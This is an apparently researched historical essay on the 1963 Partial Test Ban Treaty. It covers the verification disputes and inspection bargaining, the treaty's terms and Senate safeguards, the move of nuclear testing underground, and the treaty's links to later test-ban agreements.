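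The better criticism of Latter's theory was practical. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed it for the government, agreed that it had survived severe scrutiny but was sceptical because of the size and cost of the hole. John McCloy, a State Department disarmament adviser, thought the difficulties of building it were "almost insurmountable". The head of the CIA thought that intelligence could spot large movements of earth fairly easily. A government panel also expected the signal to shrink by a factor of about ten, not 300. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but showed a smaller effect than Latter had calculated.

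Decoupling still badly damaged the negotiations, because adding more control posts could no longer fully solve the problem of cheating. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, briefed him on the theory and the mistaken earthquake figures. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Macmillan later blamed the failure to reach an agreement in 1960 on the Americans' obsession with the "big hole".

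### McCone's proposal and the threshold plan

In August 1958, months before anyone knew the Hardtack results, AEC chairman John McCone had argued against stopping tests. He used those results to support his January 1959 proposal for an atmospheric ban, which would have left underground tests legal until the powers had solved the problem of verification. Dulles blocked the proposal, but by March he was in hospital and McCone tried again. This time McCone believed that Eisenhower agreed with him.

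Macmillan wanted any breakdown in the talks to be over the Soviet veto on inspections, not over new technical evidence. In April Eisenhower nevertheless offered a ban on atmospheric tests up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused, objecting that the Americans would keep testing underground and in space.

Khrushchev gave way on the veto in May 1959. He wrote to Eisenhower that if the governments agreed in advance on a number of inspections each year, nobody would need to vote on them. Macmillan had already suggested a fixed quota. Khrushchev thought that "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". The governments then argued over the number of inspections instead of the veto.

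In February 1960 the United States proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and at high altitude, as well as underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought equaled about 20 kilotons. The three powers would carry out joint research so they could lower the threshold later. The Soviet Union accepted most of this in March, provided that everyone also stopped smaller underground tests during the research. Eisenhower agreed to a one-year halt, overruling the Defense Department and the AEC.

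The later formulas show that neither side understood much about the limit they were discussing. Magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. The Soviet Union had accepted a threshold that would have restricted its tests there far more than American tests in Nevada.

Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev were due to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt at a summit in Paris in May 1960. The summit collapsed over the U-2 affair, but it might have failed anyway. When the Soviet negotiators finally named a number in July, they offered three inspections a year, while the West was asking for about 20.

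The joint research was also in trouble. *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky* notes that the Soviet delegates refused to include small or decoupled nuclear explosions, partly because they saw these as a way to resume weapons development. Their suspicion had some basis, since according to Richards and Zavales, the Defense Department planned to use the supposedly seismic explosions to study weapons effects as well.

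### Twenty inspections or three

The offers moved closer together over the next three years but never matched. The table shows how many inspections of Soviet territory each offer included per year.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

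The Western number fell largely because detection improved. Project Vela found fewer small Soviet earthquakes than expected and better ways to detect explosions at a distance. In July 1962 Kennedy wrote in *Letter from President Kennedy to Macmillan, July 27* that the new data substantially reduced the number of unidentified events but did not justify giving up on-site inspection completely. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", could reduce the number of inspections but would not remove the need for them.

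The American figure of 20 had come from a plan to inspect a fifth of all unidentified events, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, a single secret explosion would run a 20 per cent risk of discovery. For a series of five, the risk would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent

With only three inspections for 100 unidentified events, the risk of being caught would be 3 per cent for one secret test and 14 per cent for five. But the risk depends just as much on the number of unidentified events. If there were only 15, three inspections would cover a fifth of them and deter cheating just as well as 20 inspections of 100 events. The overestimate of Soviet earthquakes had therefore made the American demand look more necessary, and the Soviet offer more absurd, than they were.

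Real inspections could have been more or less effective than this model assumes. Intelligence could have directed inspectors to the most suspicious events. But Brown thought in 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" chance of finding proof, since a team would have to search a wide area for a hole in the ground.

Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about how much a few small secret tests would matter. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records one argument that they would matter a good deal. Scientists in the cheating country would keep working on new ideas because they could hope to test them, and that country would be ready to test at once if the treaty suddenly ended.

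A misunderstanding made the final bargaining harder. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections and said that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev believed he had met the American demand, but the Americans were asking for eight to ten. Kennedy privately authorised his disarmament chief to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not discuss anything above three. The two sides had not agreed on how the inspections would work either, so a compromise on the number might not have produced a treaty.

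### Soviet secrecy and the American military

Khrushchev objected that inspectors would be spies. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to the inspections he had offered, and that the scientists who wanted inspections were part of a plan to get spies into the country. A few months earlier the Soviet security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had given the West important information about Soviet forces.

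Khrushchev had reason to be suspicious of inspectors. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers had discussed how valuable it would be to place "qualified observers within the USSR", which would have been useful even if no one ever cheated on a test ban. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union therefore had a military interest in secrecy, much as the American generals had one in testing.

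The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a comprehensive ban without a threshold would invite cheating. But they also wanted to keep testing in all environments so that the United States would stay ahead. This second position had little to do with the difficulty of detecting tests, because everyone agreed that atmospheric tests were easy to detect.

Kennedy's leading civilian advisers did not share the Chiefs' wish to continue testing. McNamara told Kennedy in 1962 that even a comprehensive ban was likely to favour the United States, which was ahead in smaller weapons. In April 1963 he argued that the country would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. But the Senate had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority, and a treaty would probably fail if the Chiefs testified against it. In June the administration avoided publishing its latest draft of a comprehensive ban for fear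 of a "head-on collision". General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, indicated that they might find an atmospheric ban easier to accept.

### Ten days in Moscow

In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspections to gather intelligence and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He had rejected similar Western offers for years. Such a ban required no inspectors because each side could monitor it from its own territory.

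Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British negotiators, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. As instructed, they first raised a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew all his earlier concessions on inspection. When they offered safeguards against spying, he said the offer reminded him of a cat that promised not to eat the bacon lying in the room. Discussion of a comprehensive ban ended that day.

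Harriman and Hailsham then worked out the details with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Gromyko pressed for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Western negotiators put him off by saying they would have to consult their allies, and the proposal ended up in the closing communiqué. The Americans had hoped for an article allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. They dropped it after Khrushchev objected that world opinion would not understand it. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

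### What the treaty banned

In Article I, each country promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water at any place it controls, and to prevent others from doing so there. The ban covers peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests, because otherwise a country could disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion.

A further clause covers all other environments, which in practice means underground. It forbids any explosion there that causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the State" responsible for it. An underground test is therefore legal only if its debris stays within the country's borders. The clause sets no minimum amount of debris and makes no exception for accidents. It also allows for a later treaty banning underground tests.

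The negotiators never discussed what counted as debris, according to the National Security Archive. Moscow later took the word to mean radioactive particles, while Washington included gases too. In January 1965 American monitors in the Far East collected material from a Soviet underground test. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, raised it with the Soviet ambassador, who denied that any debris had left the country. American tests also leaked, and the Baneberry accident of 1970 sent particles into Canada. The two governments settled into what a State Department document calls a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise such incidents. The treaty's ban on debris crossing borders gave both governments a reason to bury their bombs carefully, but neither had much interest in enforcing it.

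Article I also forbids countries to encourage or take part in banned tests elsewhere. In 1972, the Defense Department was collecting data from French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. State Department officials thought this amounted to taking part, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

The treaty has no expiry date, but a country may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The Americans needed a withdrawal clause to win over the Senate, and wanted it to refer to nuclear explosions so that Chinese tests could justify leaving. Gromyko refused to mention explosions, possibly because this would have suggested that Moscow was under American pressure to act against China. The negotiators compromised on wording that covers Chinese tests without naming them.

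The treaty does not provide for inspections, control posts or an international organisation. The three governments had argued for five years over how to verify a test ban, and the treaty they signed left each of them to monitor the others with its own instruments.

### How far each explanation holds

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that the adequacy of verification is a political judgement. Scientists can estimate the chance of detecting a test of a given size, but governments have to decide what chance is good enough, and their decision depends on how much they fear cheating and how much they want a treaty. Richards and Zavales, who write as technical specialists, likewise call the acceptability of a monitoring system "ultimately a political question".

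In March 1959, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told other American officials that the United States would have to accept an "imperfect" system, and that Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. McCone objected that this was a "new concept". Two State Department officials replied that it had been part of the government's thinking from the start. The officials had the same seismic evidence but disagreed about how certain they needed to be.

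The claim that underground tests "could not be verified" was true of very small tests, a problem that ban supporters such as Bethe took seriously, but much less true of tests above a few kilotons. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958, had anyone built it, would have performed about ten times better than the United States considered necessary in 1963. Officials could not have known this at the time, partly because of the mistakes over Hardtack II.

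The wish to keep testing explains parts of this history that the limits of seismology cannot. In December 1958, a month before the announcement of the Hardtack data, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that the Pentagon and the AEC had misgivings about giving up tests and still wanted smaller, cleaner weapons, so their opposition cannot have started with the data. By the late 1960s, detection had reached the standard that the United States had asked for in 1963, but underground testing continued.

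The American government as a whole does not seem to have used verification as a pretext. Kennedy repeatedly lowered the number of inspections he would accept, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted the talks to fail. The wish to test underground also does little to explain Khrushchev's refusal to accept more than three inspections. By 1962 the Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests and the United States 89, so the exemption gave the Americans an early advantage.

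Uncertainty about detecting underground tests mattered most because it allowed the Joint Chiefs and their Senate allies to demand more inspections than Khrushchev would tolerate. His secrecy made their suspicions harder to answer. A better understanding of Soviet earthquakes in 1960 might have narrowed the disagreement over inspections enough for Eisenhower or Kennedy to resolve it. By July 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev had the option of a treaty that still allowed underground tests, so they could reach an agreement without settling that dispute.

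## The view that the treaty relocated testing and weakened the pressure to end it

Many people who wanted to end all nuclear testing came to see the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a bad bargain. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Boyer (1984) quotes him in *From Activism to Apathy*, a study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons after the treaty.

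Even historians who view the treaty favorably agree with part of this criticism. Burr and Montford, who call it a success for public health, argue that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons "by making underground nuclear tests a routine event". Wittner, who calls it a turning point in world history, concedes that the nuclear powers simply moved their tests underground. He adds that popular pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern. If he is right, the campaigners' success against fallout lost them much of the public support they needed to end testing altogether.

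### The price of the Senate's consent

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would probably have cost Kennedy his two-thirds majority, thought the treaty had military disadvantages. They agreed to support it on four conditions, which they called safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) reprints them. The United States would have to:

- carry out "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve its weapons;
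- maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- get better at detecting violations and at following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead Americans to lower their guard. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, opposed it outright. Time magazine reported that he doubted the United States would maintain its nuclear superiority under the treaty.

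On 10 September 1963 Kennedy gave the Senate's two party leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included all four safeguards. This helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, whose support brought other senators with it. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen senators would have had to change sides to defeat it, so Kennedy may have conceded more than he needed to, but he could not have known that when he gave the assurances.

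The safeguards support the critics' case because they show that the government promised the underground programme as a condition of ratification, rather than weapons designers discovering a loophole later. The administration also wanted to preserve flexibility for future tests. At a White House staff meeting in August, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, advised against defining an underground test too precisely, because nobody knew what the country would need to test in ten years. He said the success of treaties depended on their "artful interpretation".

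### How far the government kept its promises

The Pentagon was planning a larger underground programme before the Senate voted on the treaty. The secret part of *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)* (1963), sent to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes plans for underground tests of higher yield and for "more elaborate and complex effects tests". Roswell Gilpatric thought the number of tests already planned for the 1964 budget year was somewhat low, because the ban on atmospheric tests had created new work for the underground programme. The money was in the defence and AEC spending bills then before Congress.

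The test schedule shows that the government kept the first promise. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the country carried out 45 tests of its own in 1964 and 56 in 1968, and averaged 46 a year from 1964 to 1968. The laboratories also stayed busy, with Los Alamos and Livermore each running 24 of the 48 tests in 1966. A decade after the treaty, the Pentagon's research director was still using the reasoning behind the second safeguard, arguing that without tests, trained scientists and engineers might lose interest in nuclear work.

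Gilpatric's letter also explains why the Chiefs wanted better monitoring. The American system had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of identifying a 5-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China. In the most remote parts of the world, an explosion had to reach 200 to 500 kilotons for the system to have the same chance of identifying it. In 1964 and 1965 Washington and London secretly agreed to add monitoring stations in Britain, South Africa, Mauritius, Pakistan, Australia and Fiji.

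The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests lasted about twelve years. In January 1976 President Gerald Ford cut the requirement to a "basic capability" to resume them. Staying ready was expensive, and the tests would probably have been unpopular. Underground testing had also made them less important, which is evidence of how well moving tests underground worked for the weapons programme. In 1993 Congress banned spending on even the basic capability.

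### Tests before and after the treaty

Counts of nuclear tests differ, partly because "test" and "atmospheric" can mean different things. When a country exploded several bombs together as one test, the table counts them once. The Soviet Union's 715 tests used 969 devices. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues note in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* that tests at that Arctic site often consisted of several simultaneous explosions.

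The figures for American tests and joint British-American tests come from the US Department of Energy. The Soviet totals come from the Russian government's 1996 list, as reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. The rest come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which updates a table by a Stockholm research institute. This table counts tests in space and under water as "above ground" and excludes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It gives 1963 its own columns because annual totals do not show which tests came before August.

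| Country | Above ground, to 1962 | Underground, to 1962 | Above ground, 1963 | Underground, 1963 | Above ground, 1964–96 | Underground, 1964–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 211 | 89 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain, including joint tests | 21 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
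| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 455 | 95 | 4 | 46 | 69 | 1,377 |

The four above-ground tests of 1963 were joint British and American surface experiments in Nevada, conducted before the treaty. The three above-ground columns add up to 528, matching the worldwide total in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

Some well-informed sources give much higher figures for atmospheric tests before the treaty, such as the National Security Archive's count of 331 American and 221 Soviet tests. The Soviet figure equals the number of Soviet tests in all environments up to 1962, including two underground. The American figure must also include underground tests, since the official list has only 211 above ground.

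The three founding members of the treaty carried out 544 tests up to the end of 1962 and 1,199 from 1964 onwards. The later period was longer, but the average also rose, from about 31 tests a year to 41. Boyer points out that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five before. The comparison is a little unfair because the moratorium took up nearly three of the earlier years, but the country also held more tests from 1964 to 1968 (229) than from 1954 to 1958 (151), when the moratorium covered only the last two months.

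The claim that the treaty made underground testing routine fits the Soviet Union better than the United States. American underground testing was routine before the treaty. The Department of Energy dates year-round testing in Nevada from September 1961, and the United States held 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any year after the treaty. The Soviet Union had barely begun testing underground. It stopped all testing from late December 1962 until March 1964, partly to prepare for underground testing on a large scale, and then held 9 underground tests in 1964, 14 in 1965 and 18 in 1966. By the late 1970s it was holding up to 31 a year.

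Not all these explosions were weapons tests. The Russian list classifies 156 of the Soviet explosions as peaceful, and the United States conducted 27 tests under Plowshare, its programme to use nuclear explosions for jobs such as excavation. Even excluding these, both countries carried out hundreds of military tests after signing the treaty.

### What engineers learned to do underground

In 1963 it was unclear how much weapons designers could learn from underground tests. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Each missile carried several warheads that could strike different targets, so the warheads had to be small and light. They also had to survive nuclear explosions set off by the defenders. Walske was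 defending his own programme, but the Pentagon had planned this kind of work in 1963, when Gilpatric promised better tests of how vulnerable warheads were.

The 48 American tests of 1966 give an idea of an ordinary year in the programme. Thirty-three were mainly for developing weapons, and seven measured the effects of nuclear explosions on military equipment. Three were safety experiments, which checked that a bomb would not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Four belonged to Plowshare. The remaining test, a small explosion in Mississippi in a cavity left by an earlier test, was part of the research on detecting secret tests.

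Underground tests also helped develop enhanced-radiation weapons, or neutron bombs, which release more of their energy as radiation and less as blast. The United States added them to its arsenal in the 1970s and 1980s, when it could test them only underground.

Engineers carried out 739 of the 815 American underground tests at the bottom of vertical shafts. Larger bombs needed deeper holes and a site further from Las Vegas, where shaking could damage buildings. The AEC found one at Pahute Mesa, a high plateau in the north-west of the Nevada site. In December 1966 it exploded an 870-kiloton bomb called Greeley there at a depth of 3,991 feet (1,216 metres), slightly deeper than the 3,800 feet that the later American depth rule would have required.

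Engineers often ran effects tests in tunnels, where they could place equipment some distance from the bomb and let radiation reach it through a long pipe. Fast-closing doors then sealed the pipe before the debris arrived. The instruments closest to any underground bomb survived for only a tiny fraction of a second, so they had to send their readings by cable to recorders on the surface.

Very large underground tests also remained possible. In November 1971 the AEC exploded a bomb of about 5 megatons under Amchitka Island in Alaska to test the warhead of a missile designed to shoot down other missiles. The explosion, called Cannikin, was the largest American underground test.

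### Leaks and official silence

Moving the tests underground greatly reduced fallout but did not eliminate it. Monitors detected radioactivity beyond the test site after five of the 48 American tests in 1966, and only on the site after another 25. In 15 of those 25 tests, the radioactivity escaped only when crews drilled down for samples.

One of the five was Pin Stripe, in April 1966. Gas escaped through a crack in the ground and drifted towards the Midwest. The authorities took a herd of Nevada dairy cows off pasture and gave them dry feed to keep iodine-131 out of the milk. The AEC concluded there had been "no health risk", while the Soviet army newspaper called the leak a "tragic incident".

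The Baneberry accident of 18 December 1970 was much worse. The explosion opened a crack 315 feet (96 metres) long, and a radioactive cloud rose to 8,000 feet. An error by the test controller delayed the warning, and radiation reached a camp where hundreds of people worked. The AEC decontaminated 86 of them. It then suspended underground tests for six months and put much more effort into containment.

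Soviet underground tests continued to leak radioactive material. One test in October 1966 had a yield of about 1.2 megatons, and American monitors detected large releases again in 1971, 1973 and 1975. The National Security Archive attributes the difference between the Soviet and American records partly to public opinion, which put much less pressure on Moscow than on Washington.

The two governments' agreement to keep quiet about radioactive leaks supports the critics' argument about public pressure. In December 1971 Holsey Handyside, a State Department official, explained to a British diplomat why Washington kept complaining to Moscow in private. One aim was to reduce opposition to "all nuclear testing" by persuading the Soviet Union to contain its explosions better. Handyside evidently thought that visible contamination could turn people against underground tests too. Newspaper reports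 of American complaints had ended after 1967, probably because officials had stopped telling reporters about them, though editors may also have lost interest.

### France and China

France and China held another 69 atmospheric tests after 1963. France held 50 in all, four in the Algerian desert in 1960 and 1961 and 46 in the South Pacific between 1966 and 1974.

French atmospheric tests continued to produce fallout, and protest against them continued too. Greenpeace sent boats into the test area, and Pacific governments objected. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand obtained a ruling against the tests from the International Court of Justice, although France denied that the court had jurisdiction. France gave up atmospheric testing the following year. Protest had again stopped the fallout but not the weapons programme, and France went on to carry out 147 underground tests by 1996, almost three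 times its total above ground.

The United States helped France move its tests underground. The French defence minister asked for technical assistance in 1973, and President Ford approved it in June 1975, partly to discourage France from returning to atmospheric testing. American officials could describe this as spreading the benefits of the treaty, but they were also helping a country that had refused to join the treaty continue testing.

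China was slower to move its tests underground. In October 1976, after fallout from a Chinese test reached the United States, a Chinese diplomat told the State Department that the United States had "no credentials" to complain, given its own past tests. In 1980 another Chinese official said China would need atmospheric tests until it could test underground, and suggested that American help would speed up the move. China had already carried out a few underground tests by then. Its last atmospheric test took place in October 1980.

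### Whether public pressure really fell

There is little doubt that interest in nuclear weapons collapsed in the United States. Boyer reports that the number of magazine articles about them dropped sharply after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded when only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, though the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* dates the 16 per cent figure to 1964.

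People noticed at the time that public concern had faded. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that the "acute concern" of a year earlier had not lasted. He blamed the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of better relations with Moscow. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, found "little public concern" about whether to build defences against missiles, one of the main nuclear questions of the day.

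The Easter marches against nuclear weapons grew from about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 to half a million in 20 countries by 1964. They should have shrunk if the treaty had immediately satisfied protesters. The evidence for a rapid decline in protest is stronger in the United States than elsewhere.

It is harder to show that the end of fallout caused the decline. Boyer suggests several causes. Treaties gave an impression of progress, and tests that nobody could see made the danger feel remote. Films and novels about nuclear war became rarer, which made the danger easier to forget. Governments and industry promoted nuclear power as cheap energy, and by 1973 the United States had 37 nuclear plants. Nuclear strategy became a technical subject for a small group of experts, and ordinary people found it hard to follow.

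Wittner adds other causes in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Some campaigners were exhausted after a decade of protest, and others joined the movement against the Vietnam War. Many believed that détente, the improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow, had ended the danger.

The Vietnam War cannot have started the decline in American interest, because the United States sent its first combat units there in March 1965, a year after the Student Peace Union disbanded. The war is probably a better explanation for why interest stayed low for so long, since it occupied the people most likely to organise a revival.

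Détente is much harder to separate from the treaty, since relations were already improving when the treaty was signed and it improved them further. The poll figures fit détente better than they fit the end of fallout. The polls measured fear of war, and people had good reason to fear war less once the superpowers had survived the Cuban crisis and begun to reach agreements. Graham's collection of polls shows that fallout had never been most people's main reason for opposing tests. The end of fallout probably affected campaigners, who lost their most concrete argument, more than the wider public.

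Later events also count against the idea that protest depended on fallout. The Cannikin test aroused strong opposition, especially in Canada, because people feared it would cause earthquakes and tidal waves. Greenpeace began with a voyage to protest against it. The anti-nuclear movement revived in the late 1970s, although the superpowers were testing only underground. Wittner attributes this revival to worry about nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and renewed hostility between the superpowers.

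Some political pressure for a comprehensive ban survived, and a U.S. Senate subcommittee held hearings on one in 1971, 1972 and 1973. But no mass movement backed the senators, and Nixon had little interest in a ban. The treaty probably weakened the pressure to end testing, mainly by making people feel safer, and other causes then kept it weak for more than a decade.

### What the treaty did restrict

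Defenders of the treaty can reply that it limited weapons programmes as well as fallout. It effectively ended tests of the very largest bombs. Under the American depth rule, a bomb as powerful as Castle Bravo would need a hole about 3 kilometres deep, and one like the 50-megaton Soviet bomb of 1961 would need 4.5 kilometres. The United Nations puts the deepest underground tests at a little over 2.4 kilometres.

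Soviet tests became much smaller after the treaty. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, which uses a slightly higher count than the official one, gives a total yield of about 230 megatons for 163 tests in 1961–65 and under 7 megatons for 87 tests in 1966–70. The average yield fell from 1.4 megatons to 77 kilotons. It is less clear how much this hindered the military, because both sides increasingly wanted smaller warheads for accurate missiles, and the Soviet Union still exploded bombs of up to 4 megatons underground in the early 1970s.

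The treaty hindered research on high-altitude explosions more. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can disrupt radio and radar signals over a large area, which mattered for missile defence because a defender's own warheads might blind its radar. The United States had studied such effects in the Pacific in 1962. An underground test could check whether a warhead worked, but it could not reproduce the explosion's effects on the air.

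The Pentagon's interest in French tests suggests that this was a real loss. In 1973 it proposed sending helicopters to the French test site to transmit radar signals through a mushroom cloud and collect data for American missile defence. The White House committee that oversaw secret operations approved the plan. The Pentagon would hardly have risked a charge of breaking the treaty for data it could get in Nevada. Walske nevertheless credited underground tests with making effective missile defence possible, so the restriction slowed this work without stopping it.

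Underground tests also cost more. When France was considering moving underground in 1973, the State Department estimated that the change would add $15 million to $20 million to the cost of France's test programme, though a French ambassador had mentioned a figure of just over $1 million. The extra cost was only a minor obstacle for a government building a nuclear arsenal. American intelligence had concluded in 1964 that the cost of testing underground would not deter even a country seeking its first bomb.

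The better defence of the treaty is that a comprehensive ban was unlikely in 1963. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections, and the Joint Chiefs would have fought a comprehensive ban in the Senate. Without the partial treaty, the powers would probably have continued testing both above ground and below. Even a comprehensive ban would not have stopped the arms race, because the United States was then expanding its force to 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, and it could have armed them with designs it had already tested.

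A comprehensive ban, however, would have made the next generation of weapons harder to develop. If Walske was even partly right, missiles with multiple warheads would have been less effective or would have arrived later. But rejecting the partial treaty in 1963 would not have secured a comprehensive ban, so the move to underground testing is a poor reason to think Kennedy should have refused the treaty.

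The critics have a stronger case about the years that followed. Detection improved in the late 1960s, which made the main technical objection to a comprehensive ban much weaker. Campaigners could have used this to press the government for one, but by then few Americans were paying attention to nuclear tests.

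## The view that the partial ban was a first step to ending tests

People who regard the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a first step think it helped to bring about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three governments declared that they sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and would go on negotiating. Bill Clinton signed the comprehensive treaty on 24 September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used for the partial one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Countries carried out almost 1,400 underground tests between the two treaties, so the connection is not obvious.

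### What the partial treaty led to

Since 1963, new nuclear powers have mostly avoided testing in the atmosphere. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested only underground, although North Korea never joined the treaty. In 2017 its foreign minister suggested that it might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it did not. A possible exception to the pattern is the double flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic in September 1979, which many specialists suspect was a secret Israeli test. If they are right, Israel cared enough about the norm against atmospheric testing to hide what it had done. But a country with a few small bombs has other reasons to test underground, such as keeping foreign aircraft from collecting the debris.

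The promise to keep negotiating had more definite effects. In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries agreed to do without nuclear weapons and the five existing nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. Its preamble repeats the 1963 commitment to end all tests. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely as part of a package that included a pledge to conclude a comprehensive test ban by 1996 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). The pledge is the best evidence for the first-step view because it gave the nuclear powers a deadline and a reason to meet it.

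In 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for peaceful explosions.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Largest single explosion it allows underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 1963 | No limit |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | 1990 | 150 kilotons |
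| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | 1990 | 150 kilotons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | No | None |

The threshold treaty restricted weapons designers rather little, even though the table appears to show steady progress. Its limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and designers could learn much of what they needed about a larger weapon by testing it at reduced yield. Seismographs could already detect far smaller explosions, so verification does not explain why the two governments chose such a high limit.

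The partial treaty could also be amended into a comprehensive one. A third of its members can call a conference to consider an amendment, and in January 1991 members met to discuss extending the ban to underground tests. But an amendment needs the consent of all three founders, and the United States and Britain opposed the extension.

### Better seismology

By the late 1960s seismologists could recognise an explosion more reliably by comparing its P-waves with its surface waves than by looking at the direction of the first movement. In an earthquake a large area of rock slips, which sends strong, slow waves along the surface of the earth. An explosion is more compact and briefer, so its surface waves are usually much weaker than those of an earthquake with P-waves of the same size. Seismologists worked this out with records from a worldwide network of standard seismographs that the United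 States had paid for under Project Vela.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. The group worked for two decades, compared with the eight weeks the experts of 1958 had, and organised three worldwide trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The third trial became the prototype for the comprehensive treaty's monitoring system, so much of the technical work was already finished when governments negotiated the ban.

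The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how to convert a tremor into a yield. In the 1980s the threshold treaty was stuck in the Senate over allegations of Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The modern formulas for the two countries' test sites show how an honest mistake could produce such an allegation. At the main Soviet site, a lawful explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of:

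4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 6.08

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that tremor would get:

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, so Y = about 470 kilotons

American agencies did allow for the difference in rock, but they argued for years about how large the allowance should be.

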